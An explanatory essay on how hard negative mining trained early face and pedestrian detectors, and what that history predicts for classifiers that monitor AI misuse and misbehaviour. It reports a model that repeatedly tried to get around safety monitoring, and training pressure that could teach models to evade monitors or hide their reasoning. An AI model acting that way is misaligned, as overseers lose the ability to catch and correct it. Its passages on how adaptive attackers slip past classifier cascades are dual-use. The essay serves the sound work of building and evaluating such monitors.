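# What the History of Hard Negative Mining Predicts About AI Monitors That Models and Users Try to Evade

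## Monitors, hard examples and evasion

Hard negative mining is a method of training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into those it should flag and those it should let pass. Developers train the classifier, run it over cases whose right answers they know, add the ones it gets wrong to the training data, and train it again. The method helped make face and pedestrian detectors usable. Companies that build AI systems now run similar loops to train classifiers that detect people misusing those systems and the systems themselves misbehaving. Some of the cases these classifiers should flag come from people or AI systems under pressure to get past them, a problem that face and pedestrian detectors mostly did not have.

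A classifier monitor is a model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and flags those that look harmful. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Misuse monitors check for harmful requests by users, while misbehaviour monitors check for harmful or deceptive conduct by the AI system itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs both. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited requests such as malware development. It also describes a newer classifier that checks models under test for attempts to break out of the testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

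*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring as a safeguard alongside training data filtering, further training of the finished model, access controls, and evaluations before release.

### From a score to a flag

A classifier gives each case a score, usually an estimate of how likely the case is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it. How to handle flagged cases is a separate decision. The system may refuse to answer, send the exchange to a human reviewer, or pass it to a slower and better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word) the AI model writes and cuts the answer off once the score crosses the threshold.

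Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which matters most to the people who have to act on the flags.

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises both its recall, the share of attacks it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent questions it flags. Recall alone is therefore almost meaningless, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared classifiers by their recall across false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. They used a logarithmic scale to give more weight to the low rates, where performance decides whether a company can put a classifier into production.

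A classifier's false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the developer tests it on. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection that had gone through the same filters. The rate rose because the ordinary conversations in LMSYS-Chat were harder for the monitors to classify, not because the monitors or anyone's intentions had changed.

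### When harm is rare

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and that its monitor has a recall of 90%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and misses 10. How many harmless exchanges it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 90 | about 38,000 | about 0.24% |
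| 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | about 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | about 90 | about 50% |

At the first false-alarm rate, a reviewer would read about 420 flagged exchanges for each harmful one. At the second, which is less than a seventh of the first, the reviewer would still read more than 50. The rate would have to fall to about nine false alarms per million harmless exchanges for a flag to be as likely right as wrong.

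The traffic in this example is invented, but the first two rates come from real classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a successor flagged 0.05% of traffic. Both figures are shares of all traffic, including harmful exchanges, so they only approximate false-alarm rates. The difference is negligible here because only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful.

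The general formula is short. If *p* is the share of cases that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

When *p* is tiny, the term with *f* dominates, so perfect recall would help very little. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it would add ten correct flags a day and raise precision from 0.24% to 0.26%.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson analyzed it for software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged about 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70%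 of the traces, with the same false-alarm rate, that share would fall only to about 58%. The fallacy is forgetting the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is. For example, if a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson also worried that the people answering alarms would stop trusting them. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Anthropic similarly found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed an AI monitor's correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

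The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a flag. Five thousand wrong refusals among 10 million exchanges might be tolerable, but closing 5,000 accounts by mistake would be a scandal. If a flag only sends the exchange to a better classifier, the first classifier can raise far more false alarms than would be acceptable in a final decision. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built works this way, sending about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

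Test results can hide all of this, because test sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic does. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the monitor with the 0.38% false-alarm rate would flag 900 of the harmful ones and about four of the harmless ones, for a precision above 99%. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial service that screens text for harm, makes the same point about balanced test sets and so also calculates precision assuming that 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. At 1%, the example monitor would have a precision of about 71%, and harm is a thousand times rarer than that in the imagined service.

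A filter outage at Anthropic gave an accidental measurement of how rare harm is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company discovered its blocking classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Anthropic then had one of its models search every human message from that period for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system to find its weaknesses). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both good and harm.

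Paid contractors differ from the general public, so the count applies only loosely to an open service. More importantly for what follows, if the searching model missed a harmful conversation, the human readers never saw it. A company can count false alarms by checking the conversations its monitor flagged, but to count the harmful ones it missed, the company needs another way to find them.

### Hard negatives and missed attacks

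A positive is a case that the classifier should flag, such as a face or an attack, and a negative is a case that it should let pass. A hard negative is a negative that the current classifier flags or nearly flags, such as a coat stand for a pedestrian detector, or a pharmacology student's question about how a nerve agent acts on the body for a misuse monitor. A missed attack is a positive that the current classifier lets pass, which some researchers call a hard positive. In hard-example mining, developers search for both kinds of case, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier.

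Mining in image detection mostly collected false alarms because they were easy to gather. Photographs contain far more background than objects. A developer could run a half-trained pedestrian detector over pictures with no people in them, and every detection was a mistake that could be used as a training example without further labeling. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, used the phrase "data-mining hard negative examples", and their algorithm became known as hard negative mining.

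Missed attacks come from somebody who wants to evade the monitor, so a developer cannot find them by searching innocent material. The developer has to think of the attack, pay others to think of it, have a machine generate it, or learn of it after it has worked. Training on a missed attack also has the opposite effect to training on a hard negative. It makes the classifier flag more cases in some region instead of fewer, and that region may include the student's question.

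*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) uses "hard negatives" to mean malicious prompts that consistently evade a detector. "Negative" here refers to the detector's verdict, since it has wrongly classed the prompt as harmless. In image detection, where the usage is older, "negative" refers to the true label, so these prompts would count as missed attacks. A good result from mining them is therefore evidence about recall on attacks. The success of pedestrian detectors doesn't support that result, because it came largely from removing false alarms.

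### What stands on the other side of the classifier

Whether mining works may depend on how the source of the errors responds to being caught. Three situations need separating.

In the simplest case, the examples do not change in response to the detector. A coat stand that fooled a pedestrian detector looks the same after the developer retrains the detector, so a correction made today is still useful tomorrow. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) credits Felzenszwalb and colleagues with proving that, for a family of classifiers called support vector machines, a form of mining converges on the best solution for the entire dataset. The proof applies to a fixed dataset. Most users of an AI system do not adapt to the monitor either. Their questions drift with the news and the school year, but a nurse asking about a fatal dose of paracetamol does not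 rephrase the question to set off the monitor.

An adaptive attacker changes tactics in response to the classifier in place. After a refusal, the attacker rewords the request, puts it in code or scatters it across a longer text, and keeps whatever works. Because this search targets the classifier's current weak points, recall on last month's attacks can be a poor guide to recall on next month's. In the cost-saving study, Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers partly on prompts that red-teamers had written against other systems, without knowing of the new detection methods. They warned that the classifiers might do worse under direct attack. They were particularly wary of putting a classifier that uses little compute in front of a stronger one, because an attacker who gets a prompt past the first never faces the second.

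An AI system can also play this attacker's role. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in environments that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated tasks, where it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. It was looking for a way past an obstacle, much as a person might, and was not being retrained on the monitor's verdicts during those tasks.

The remaining case is a model whose training rewards it for not being flagged. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, the model can score better by misbehaving less, which the developer wants, or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Both earn the same score, so training doesn't favor the first over the second. The model can learn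 the second without intending to deceive anyone or knowing that a monitor exists, and whatever it learns remains after training ends.

Anthropic treats this as a real risk. It built a classifier to catch escape attempts during reinforcement learning, and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic also tries to keep its models' written reasoning out of the scoring, because it worries that scoring the reasoning could teach them to hide what they are actually reasoning about. It found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally scored that reasoning.

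Hard negative mining worked for image detectors, where the background does not react to the detector. The question is whether it can also produce monitors that stay reliable against users who adapt and models under training pressure. A reliable monitor must combine high recall with a tolerably low false-alarm rate, since either is easy to achieve alone. Besides the record of image detectors, the evidence includes tests on attacks that developers kept out of the training data, red-teaming of successive versions of one defence, measurements of how mined examples change a classifier's treatment of harmless requests, experiments that repeat the cycle of attack and retraining, and experiments that train a model against its own monitor. A score on a fixed list of old attacks is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform against an opponent who has seen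 it and can try again.

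## How hard negative mining made face and pedestrian detectors work

A face detector finds the faces in a photograph and marks where they are. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s mostly used sliding-window detectors, which reduce this task to a long series of yes-or-no decisions. The detector places a small window over one corner of the picture, and a classifier decides whether the window shows a face. The detector then shifts the window by a pixel or two and repeats the test. After covering the whole picture, it shrinks the picture slightly and starts again, so that larger faces fit the window.

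Felzenszwalb and colleagues estimate that a single photograph can yield about 100,000 windows. Nearly all of them show background, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1 background window in 10,000 raises about ten false alarms per photograph. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, describe an early classifier with a similar false alarm rate, which found 95% of faces and wrongly flagged 1 background window in 14,084. Their longer account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), puts the rate that a practical detector needs at about one in a million.

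It was also hard to choose the non-faces to train the classifier on. A representative sample of faces is easy to collect, but there is no obvious way to sample everything else. Windows chosen at random mostly show sky, wall or grass, which even a poor classifier rejects. The useful negatives are the rare windows that resemble a face, such as a fold of curtain that looks like two eyes and a nose. Training on every window would have included them, but a few hundred photographs contain tens of millions of windows, far more than the computers of the time could handle.

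### Searching scenery for mistakes

In *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) started with a small set of non-faces as negative examples and added the false alarms that the classifier raised on a series of images. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy, and the term "bootstrapping" appears in many later papers as another name for hard negative mining.

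Sung and Poggio don't report how many times they repeated the cycle. They ended up with 43,166 non-faces and 4,150 faces, and most of the faces were mirror images or slight rotations of 1,067 originals. On 301 laboratory portraits, the system found 96.3% of the faces and raised three false alarms. On 23 harder pictures, some of them poor newspaper scans, it found 79.9% of 149 faces and raised five false alarms.

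Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* (1995), applied the same idea to a neural network. Their procedure is simple enough to give in full:

1. Create 1,000 non-faces out of random pixels.
2. Train the network on the faces and the current non-faces.
3. Run the network on a picture of scenery that contains no faces, and collect every window it classes as a face.
4. Add up to 250 of these windows, chosen at random, to the non-faces. Return to step 2.

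The 120 scenery pictures contained 146 million windows. A typical training run picked about 8,000 of them, or roughly 1 in 18,000. This took at least 32 rounds, because each round picked no more than 250.

Mining alone still left too many false alarms. On 42 test pictures, one of these networks found 89.9% of the faces but raised 507 false alarms, about 12 per picture. Rowley and colleagues therefore trained two networks from different random starting points. Each network had mined its own negatives, so the two tended to make different mistakes. After merging overlapping detections, the researchers kept only those on which both networks agreed, which cut the false alarms to 15. The share of faces found also fell, to 78.7%, because the system now missed any face that either network missed.

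### The cascade

Viola and Jones built mining into the structure of the detector. Their classifiers use simple measurements, such as whether a strip across the eyes is darker than the strip of cheek below it. A learning method called AdaBoost picks useful measurements one at a time and combines them into a weighted vote. After each pick, it gives more weight to the training examples that the latest measurement misclassified, so it concentrates on hard examples even within a fixed training set.

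The detector chains many such classifiers in a cascade. Every window goes to the first stage, which uses only two measurements. Each later stage examines only the windows that passed the previous one, so the program spends no more time on a window once a stage rejects it. A window counts as a detection only if it passes every stage.

To train each new stage, Viola and Jones ran the unfinished cascade over pictures without faces and used the windows that got through, all of them false alarms, as negatives. Sung and Poggio had retrained one classifier on its mistakes, whereas Viola and Jones left the existing stages alone and added another to reject what they let through.

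Suppose each stage passes 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the background. The overall rates are then products of the stage rates:

| Stages | Faces that pass | Background that passes | False alarms per 100,000 background windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 30% | 30,000 |
| 5 | about 95% | about 0.24% | about 243 |
| 10 | about 90% | about 0.0006% | about 0.6 |

A complete detector that passed 30% of the background would be terrible, but ten such stages in a row pass only 0.30¹⁰ of it, or about six windows in a million, while keeping 0.99¹⁰ of the faces, or about 90%. The rates can be multiplied even if the stages' mistakes aren't independent, because each rate counts only the windows that reach that stage. But the background that reaches the tenth stage has already passed nine classifiers, so the tenth needs many more measurements than the first to reject 70% of it.

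Multiplying the stages' pass rates also lowers recall, since no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one rejects. If each of the finished detector's 38 stages had passed only 99% of faces, about 68% would have made it through all of them. To keep 90%, each stage must pass about 99.7%. Viola and Jones therefore lowered the threshold of every stage until it let nearly all faces through, and relied on the large number of stages to remove the background.

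They trained the detector on 4,916 faces and 9,500 face-free pictures containing about 350 million windows. They trained the first stage on random background windows, then collected up to 6,000 new false alarms before training each of the other 37 stages. They needed a large supply of background because false alarms become rarer as a detector improves. After ten stages like those in the table, 350 million background windows would yield only about 2,100 false alarms.

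On 130 test pictures with 507 faces, the Viola and Jones detector found 92.9% of the faces with 95 false alarms, fewer than one per picture. A later version of the Rowley detector found 89.2% with the same number of false alarms. At a stricter setting of ten false alarms, the Rowley detector did better, finding 83.2% of the faces compared with 76.1% for Viola and Jones. On the 23 pictures that Sung and Poggio had used, the Viola and Jones detector found 77.8% of the faces with five false alarms, slightly below the 79.9% that Viola and Jones credit to Sung and Poggio's 1998 journal article.

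The large gain was in speed. The detector needed only eight of its 6,060 measurements for an average window, and it could process 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer of the time, about 15 times as fast as the Rowley detector.

Viola and Jones also ran a small experiment to test what the cascade itself contributed. They compared a cascade of ten classifiers, each with 20 measurements, with a single 200-measurement classifier trained on all the examples collected for the ten stages. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast. We can learn less about mining from this experiment, because both detectors learned from the same mined windows. Viola and Jones did point out that without the cascade, it would have been hard to choose windows for training the single classifier.

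### Pedestrians, and a proof

Pedestrians vary more than faces seen from the front. Their clothes, poses and surroundings differ, so brightness patterns like "eyes darker than cheeks" are little help. In 2005 Dalal and Triggs divided each window into small patches and counted the edge directions in each patch, producing what are called histograms of oriented gradients. They trained a support vector machine on these histograms, ran it once over the person-free training photographs to collect false detections, and retrained it with those added. They measured how many people the detector missed at a given false-alarm rate per window. The detector won the 2006 PASCAL challenge, an annual competition in finding objects in photographs.

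Measuring errors per window turned out to be a mistake. When researchers switched to counting false alarms per image in 2009, some early detectors looked worse (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014, *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?*). One detector with a more elaborate support vector machine beat its predecessors under the old measure but not under the new one. *New Features and Insights for Pedestrian Detection* (Walk, Majer and colleagues, 2010) found that the test procedures of the time also left out details important enough to distort the results. Comparisons between pedestrian detectors from before about 2010 therefore deserve some caution.

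In 2010, Felzenszwalb and colleagues extended the Dalal-Triggs detector with separate templates for parts of the object, such as a head or a shoulder, which could shift slightly relative to the whole. They also gave hard negative mining a mathematical basis. Until then, researchers had sensibly collected some mistakes and retrained a few times, but they stopped when they ran out of time or computing power, and they had no assurance that the resulting detector resembled one trained on all the data.

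The mathematics begins with what a support vector machine minimises. Each training example *x* has a label *y*, which is +1 for a person and −1 for background. The classifier gives the example a score *f*(*x*), a weighted sum of the measurements that describe the window. Training looks for the list of weights *β* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*β*) = ½‖*β*‖² + *c* Σ max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)).

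The first term penalizes large weights. The sum is the total loss over the training examples, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two. An example adds nothing to the loss if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The range of scores between −1 and +1 is called the margin.

Felzenszwalb and colleagues use this margin to define an example as hard if *y f*(*x*) < 1 and easy if *y f*(*x*) > 1. A patch of wall with a score of −1.7 is therefore easy, while a coat stand with a score of +0.3 is hard and also a false alarm. A lamp post with a score of −0.4 is correctly classified as background, but it is still hard because its score is above −1. Earlier methods collected only misclassified examples, so they would have skipped the lamp post.

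The algorithm keeps a small working set of examples, the cache, taken from a full training set that may be too large to use all at once:

1. Train the classifier on the cache alone, until it reaches the best possible weights for the cache.
2. Look for hard examples in the full training set. If all of them are already in the cache, stop.
3. Remove any number of easy examples from the cache.
4. Add examples from the full training set, including at least one hard example that was not in the cache. Return to step 1.

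Their first theorem is that if the algorithm stops, it has found the best weights for the full training set, even though it only ever trained on the cache. When it stops, no example outside the cache is hard, so none of them adds any loss, and the current weights have the same total on the full set as on the cache. No other weights can do better on the full set, because it contains everything in the cache and extra examples can never reduce the loss. Any weights that beat the current ones on the full set would also beat them on the cache, and step 1 has already found the best weights for the cache. The formula also has only one minimum, so the two solutions are identical.

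The wider definition of "hard" matters because an algorithm that collected only outright mistakes could leave the lamp post out of the cache forever, even though it still adds loss. The best weights for the cache might then differ from the best weights for the full set.

The second theorem is that the algorithm always stops. Removing easy examples in step 3 doesn't change the minimum loss on the cache, because those examples add no loss at the current weights or at any weights very close to them. Step 4 then adds at least one example with positive loss at the current weights. Only those weights achieved the old minimum, so the new minimum must be higher. Because the minimum rises every round, the same cache can never occur twice. A finite training set has only finitely many possible caches, so the algorithm must stop.

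The second theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes, because a training set of just 100 examples has about 10³⁰ possible caches. In practice, Felzenszwalb and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and collected hard negatives in each round until they reached a memory limit. The detectors they tested were therefore not guaranteed to have reached the optimum that the first theorem describes.

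The training photographs had a box around each person but no marks for the head or shoulders, so the program had to estimate where these moving parts were. The proofs still hold if its estimates for the people stay fixed, but the full training procedure also revises those estimates and can settle on a solution that is not the best. Both proofs also require the full training set to stay the same throughout, and an opponent who keeps writing new examples would change it.

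The optimum is guaranteed only for the training photographs, so whether a detector works on new ones has to be tested. The PASCAL benchmark scores detectors by average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of recall. Felzenszwalb and colleagues had the best score in 9 of 20 object categories and the second best in 8. Training one model took about four hours on a desktop computer.

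### How much of the improvement came from mining

Nearly all these detectors used mining, but they also used new measurements, new classifiers and more data. Few experiments changed only the mining, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

In 1994, Sung and Poggio partly tested how much mining helped. Their system described each window by its distance from 12 typical patterns, six of them faces and six of them non-faces that resemble faces. They derived the non-face patterns from 6,189 false alarms raised by an early version of the system. When they replaced the six non-face patterns with six more faces, recall on the harder test pictures fell from 79.9% to 69.6% and false alarms rose from 5 to 74. Both versions used 12 patterns, so the mined non-faces must have carried information that more faces could not supply. But this comparison tested only one use of the mined windows, and it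 didn't show how the system would have performed if Sung and Poggio had never mined any.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) ran a cleaner comparison in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* By then, detectors often used one neural network to propose regions likely to contain an object and a second classifier to judge them. They noticed that this design worked well for objects in general but poorly for pedestrians. They suspected this was because the network represented small, distant people too coarsely and had been trained without hard negative mining. In pedestrian detection, most false alarms come from background that looks like a person, whereas a general detector is more likely to confuse one kind of object with another.

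They began with about 50,000 pedestrian examples and as many random background regions. They then ran six rounds of mining with a large collection of decision trees, adding about 5,000 hard negatives each time, and trained the original neural-network classifier on the resulting data. Its miss rate, averaged over settings between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image, fell from 16.2% to 14.3%. The decision trees, trained on the same mined data and using the same features, reached 13.7%. Most of their advantage over the original classifier therefore came from mining rather than from the change of classifier.

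That is about one-eighth fewer misses, a useful but modest improvement. Better features reduced misses more in the same study. With mining used throughout, the decision trees missed 18.2% of pedestrians when they had the coarsest features and 9.6% when they had the best combination of finer ones.

The wider history of pedestrian detection looks similar. Omran and colleagues reviewed more than 40 detectors and concluded that better features explain much of the progress since Viola and Jones. The Viola-Jones cascade had worked well on faces, but even with hard negative mining it missed 95% of pedestrians on the Caltech benchmark, which uses video from a car driving through city traffic. Adding edge directions and colour brought the miss rate down to about 56%, and a more thorough search over how to pool those measurements brought it to about 50%. Omran and colleagues also trained their own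 detectors, using the same learning method and a few rounds of hard negative mining while varying the features, and found that richer features gave better results.

Mining can find a classifier's mistakes, but retraining on them won't teach it to tell a lamp post from a pedestrian if the two look the same in the measurements it receives. The modest gain from mining in the 2016 experiment does not show that mining had always contributed little. The network that proposed regions had already discarded nearly all the easy background, so the comparison began with much harder negatives than a 1990s detector would have got from a random sample.

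*Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) suggests that mined examples can still help a detector that already trains on its hardest cases. The method finds hard negatives in ordinary video. If a detector sees a pedestrian in one frame but not in the frames just before and after, the detection is probably a mistake. The researchers used nearly 15,000 video frames with such flickers to retrain a pedestrian detector.

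The detector's miss rate fell from 23.8% to 18.8%. Training for longer on its own lowered it to 22.4%. Adding the same video frames with every confident detection marked as a pedestrian, flickers included, helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from correcting the mistakes in those frames.

The benefit varied among other detectors. With a stronger pedestrian detector, the mined negatives reduced false alarms at strict settings but also lowered recall. They made almost no difference to face detection. Frames in which the detector had briefly missed a real face helped more.

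### Choosing hard examples during training

Repeatedly stopping training to search for mistakes is awkward for large neural networks, which learn through many thousands of small updates and may take days to train. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, by Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, removes these interruptions. As the network processes a photograph, the program calculates the current loss for each candidate region and updates the network using only the regions with high loss. The set of hard examples therefore changes as the network improves, and there is no cache to maintain.

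Shrivastava and colleagues reported consistent improvements on the PASCAL benchmark and larger ones on MS COCO, a bigger and harder set of photographs. The method also let them drop several rules of thumb that had needed careful tuning. Their best scores on PASCAL 2007 and 2012, 78.9% and 76.3%, came from combining the method with other advances, so they don't show how much mining added.

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, keeps every example and changes how much each one counts. Let *q* be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The usual loss is −log *q*, which is small when the network is confident and right. Focal loss multiplies it by a further factor:

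focal loss = −(1 − *q*)^*γ* log *q*.

The developer chooses *γ*, often setting it to 2. With *γ* at 2, if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.0001, and the example has almost no influence on training. If the probability is 0.1, the factor is 0.81, and the example keeps most of its influence.

A photograph might have 100,000 easy background windows, each at *q* = 0.99, and ten hard ones, each at *q* = 0.1. The easy windows contribute about 1,005 to the usual loss and the hard ones about 23. The easy windows therefore outweigh the hard ones by more than 40 to 1, even though the network has almost nothing left to learn from them. With focal loss and *γ* = 2, the easy windows contribute about 0.1 and the hard ones about 19.

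Mining and focal loss address the same imbalance. Mining either includes an example or leaves it out, while focal loss gives each example a weight that rises with the detector's error on it. But neither method distinguishes instructive examples from mislabelled ones. If someone has marked a pedestrian as background, a good detector will confidently classify it as a pedestrian, and both methods will treat this apparent error as one of the most important examples in the training set.

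### Free labels and a passive background

Wrong labels were hardly a concern for most of the detectors described here, because the researchers mined photographs known to contain no faces or no people. Once a person had checked a photograph, all 100,000 windows in it could be correctly labeled as negatives, and the search could run for weeks without anyone checking its results.

In the video experiment, a flicker was not always a mistake by the detector, so the researchers checked samples of the mined labels by hand. Of 511 supposed non-faces, 453 were non-faces, 16 were faces, and the rest were too unclear to classify. Errors were more common in the pedestrian sample, where 244 of 328 supposed background examples were background, 21 were unclear, and 63, almost one in five, were pedestrians. The researchers warned that online hard example mining could magnify such errors, and they left it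 out when training on faces because it lowered performance. A face detector that used focal loss got slightly worse after they added the mined video, possibly because focal loss also magnified the errors.

Checking every detection by hand would have avoided the problem but taken a lot of work. A modern detector might raise one false alarm per thousand images, so a person would have to look through about a thousand images to find each hard negative. The operator of a misuse monitor has a similar difficulty with live traffic, because someone has to work out whether a flagged conversation is a false alarm or a real attack before using it for training.

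Photographs without people needed no labeling, but they could reveal only false alarms, never a missed person, and the detectors still missed some faces. The Viola-Jones detector became unreliable when a face was tilted by more than about 15 degrees, and it usually failed when something covered the eyes. Rowley and colleagues' detector missed babies with their fingers in their mouths, because the training data contained few of them. Sung and Poggio's missed a *Star Trek* character who wears a metal visor. Fixing these misses required more pictures of faces, with the faces marked, rather than more scenery.

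Searching through pictures that don't contain the target object also can't find some kinds of false alarm. The 20 most confident false alarms from Felzenszwalb and colleagues' cat detector were all real cats' faces. They counted as mistakes because the detector had drawn its box around the face, while the scoring rules required a box around the whole cat.

The other condition was that the background did not react to the detector. Viola and Jones searched the same 9,500 pictures before every stage from the second to the thirty-eighth. The curtains and lamp posts in new photographs resembled the old ones closely enough for the corrections to work on them too. No one gained by making the background look like a face, so the false alarms that remained after each round came from a fixed supply, and 37 rounds of mining could reduce them.

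## Three predictions for AI monitors

People and AI systems, unlike the background of a photograph, can react to the classifier that checks them, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sharma and colleagues, who train misuse monitors at Anthropic, argue that developers can build reliable monitors by generating many attacks and training on them. In effect, they predict that hard-example mining will carry over from photographs to text. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make models fail, expect a determined opponent to keep finding ways to evade the classifier. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, consider the classifier less important than the system around it: who may use the model, how many tries they get, and what happens when a reviewer catches them.

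### Mining carries over

Hard negative mining could improve a pedestrian detector only as far as the detector's features allowed. Anthropic's monitors start with much better features because they are either language models fine-tuned as classifiers or small classifiers that read a language model's activations. A language model already connects a French sentence with its English equivalent and a chemical with its trade name, so the developer doesn't have to teach these connections one attack at a time.

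Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of a large model's computation a monitor can reuse. They retrained only the model's last layer, on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The resulting classifier did about as well as a separate, fully trained classifier a quarter of the model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear gain over retraining one.

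The lightly retrained classifiers matched some fully trained ones in the final test, even though they made larger errors on prompts like those in the training data. The final test included disguises absent from the training data and prompts from human red-teamers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger underlying model helped the classifiers generalise to unfamiliar prompts. This supports the argument from general features quite well, although nobody had written the test prompts to defeat these particular classifiers.

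Sharma and colleagues also have an answer to the shortage of missed attacks to train on. They have language models write the attacks:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and restricted topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic, along with answers to them.
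3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, and combine them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents further attacks.

The labels take almost no work, because the developers know which topic each text came from. They can use the constitution to generate both attacks and, from its permitted topics, harmless requests that resemble them, whereas face-free photographs supplied only negatives. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts kept out of training, a model guarded by these classifiers refused more than 95%, while the same model without them refused 14%.

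Finally, Sharma and colleagues argue that an attack has to leave the model useful. They worry most about people without expertise who want help making a chemical or biological weapon. These people cannot check the science, so they need reliable answers. They also need answers to most of the many questions they will have along the way, in enough detail to act on. A trick that extracts one vague paragraph isn't enough, so the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain.

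A disguised request has to remain clear enough for the model to interpret, and the answer has to come back in a form that the user can read. An attacker therefore needs a disguise that the model can interpret but the monitor can't. There should be fewer such disguises the closer the monitor comes to matching the model's ability to interpret them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that disguises also tend to make the model less capable, though by widely varying amounts, and they expect attackers to find ones that reduce its capability less.

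These predictions don't imply that monitors will be perfect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries usually develop new attacks. They hope to make universal jailbreaks rare and hard to develop while keeping false alarms at a rate users will tolerate.

The argument from usefulness is weaker for misbehaviour monitors. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could rewrite the constitution to cover misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. But a model that hides its own misconduct only has to complete the task. It doesn't have to make itself understood to an inexperienced user, so secrecy may hinder it much less.

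### An adaptive attacker breaks the analogy

The mining theorems show exactly where an adaptive attacker causes trouble. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that their algorithm eventually stops, with the best weights *β* for the full training set *D*. Suppose a developer trains a monitor this way and puts it into service. An attacker then writes a new request *x* that gets past it. Its correct label is +1, because it is an attack, but the monitor gives it a score *f*(*x*) below zero. If the developer adds *x* to the training set, the total loss at the old weights becomes

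*L*(*β*) on the larger set = *L*(*β*) on *D* + *c*(1 − *f*(*x*)).

The added term is greater than *c* because *f*(*x*) is negative. The weights were the best possible for *D*, but they may not be the best for the larger set. The proof no longer applies, because it required every hard example to be in the cache and the attacker has written one that isn't.

The proof that mining stops fails for a related reason. It assumes that the minimum loss on the cache rises every round and that only finitely many caches are possible. Each new attack added to the training set doubles the number of possible caches, so an attacker who keeps writing new attacks can keep the process going. Contests of this kind may still stabilize under other conditions, but showing that would take a different proof.

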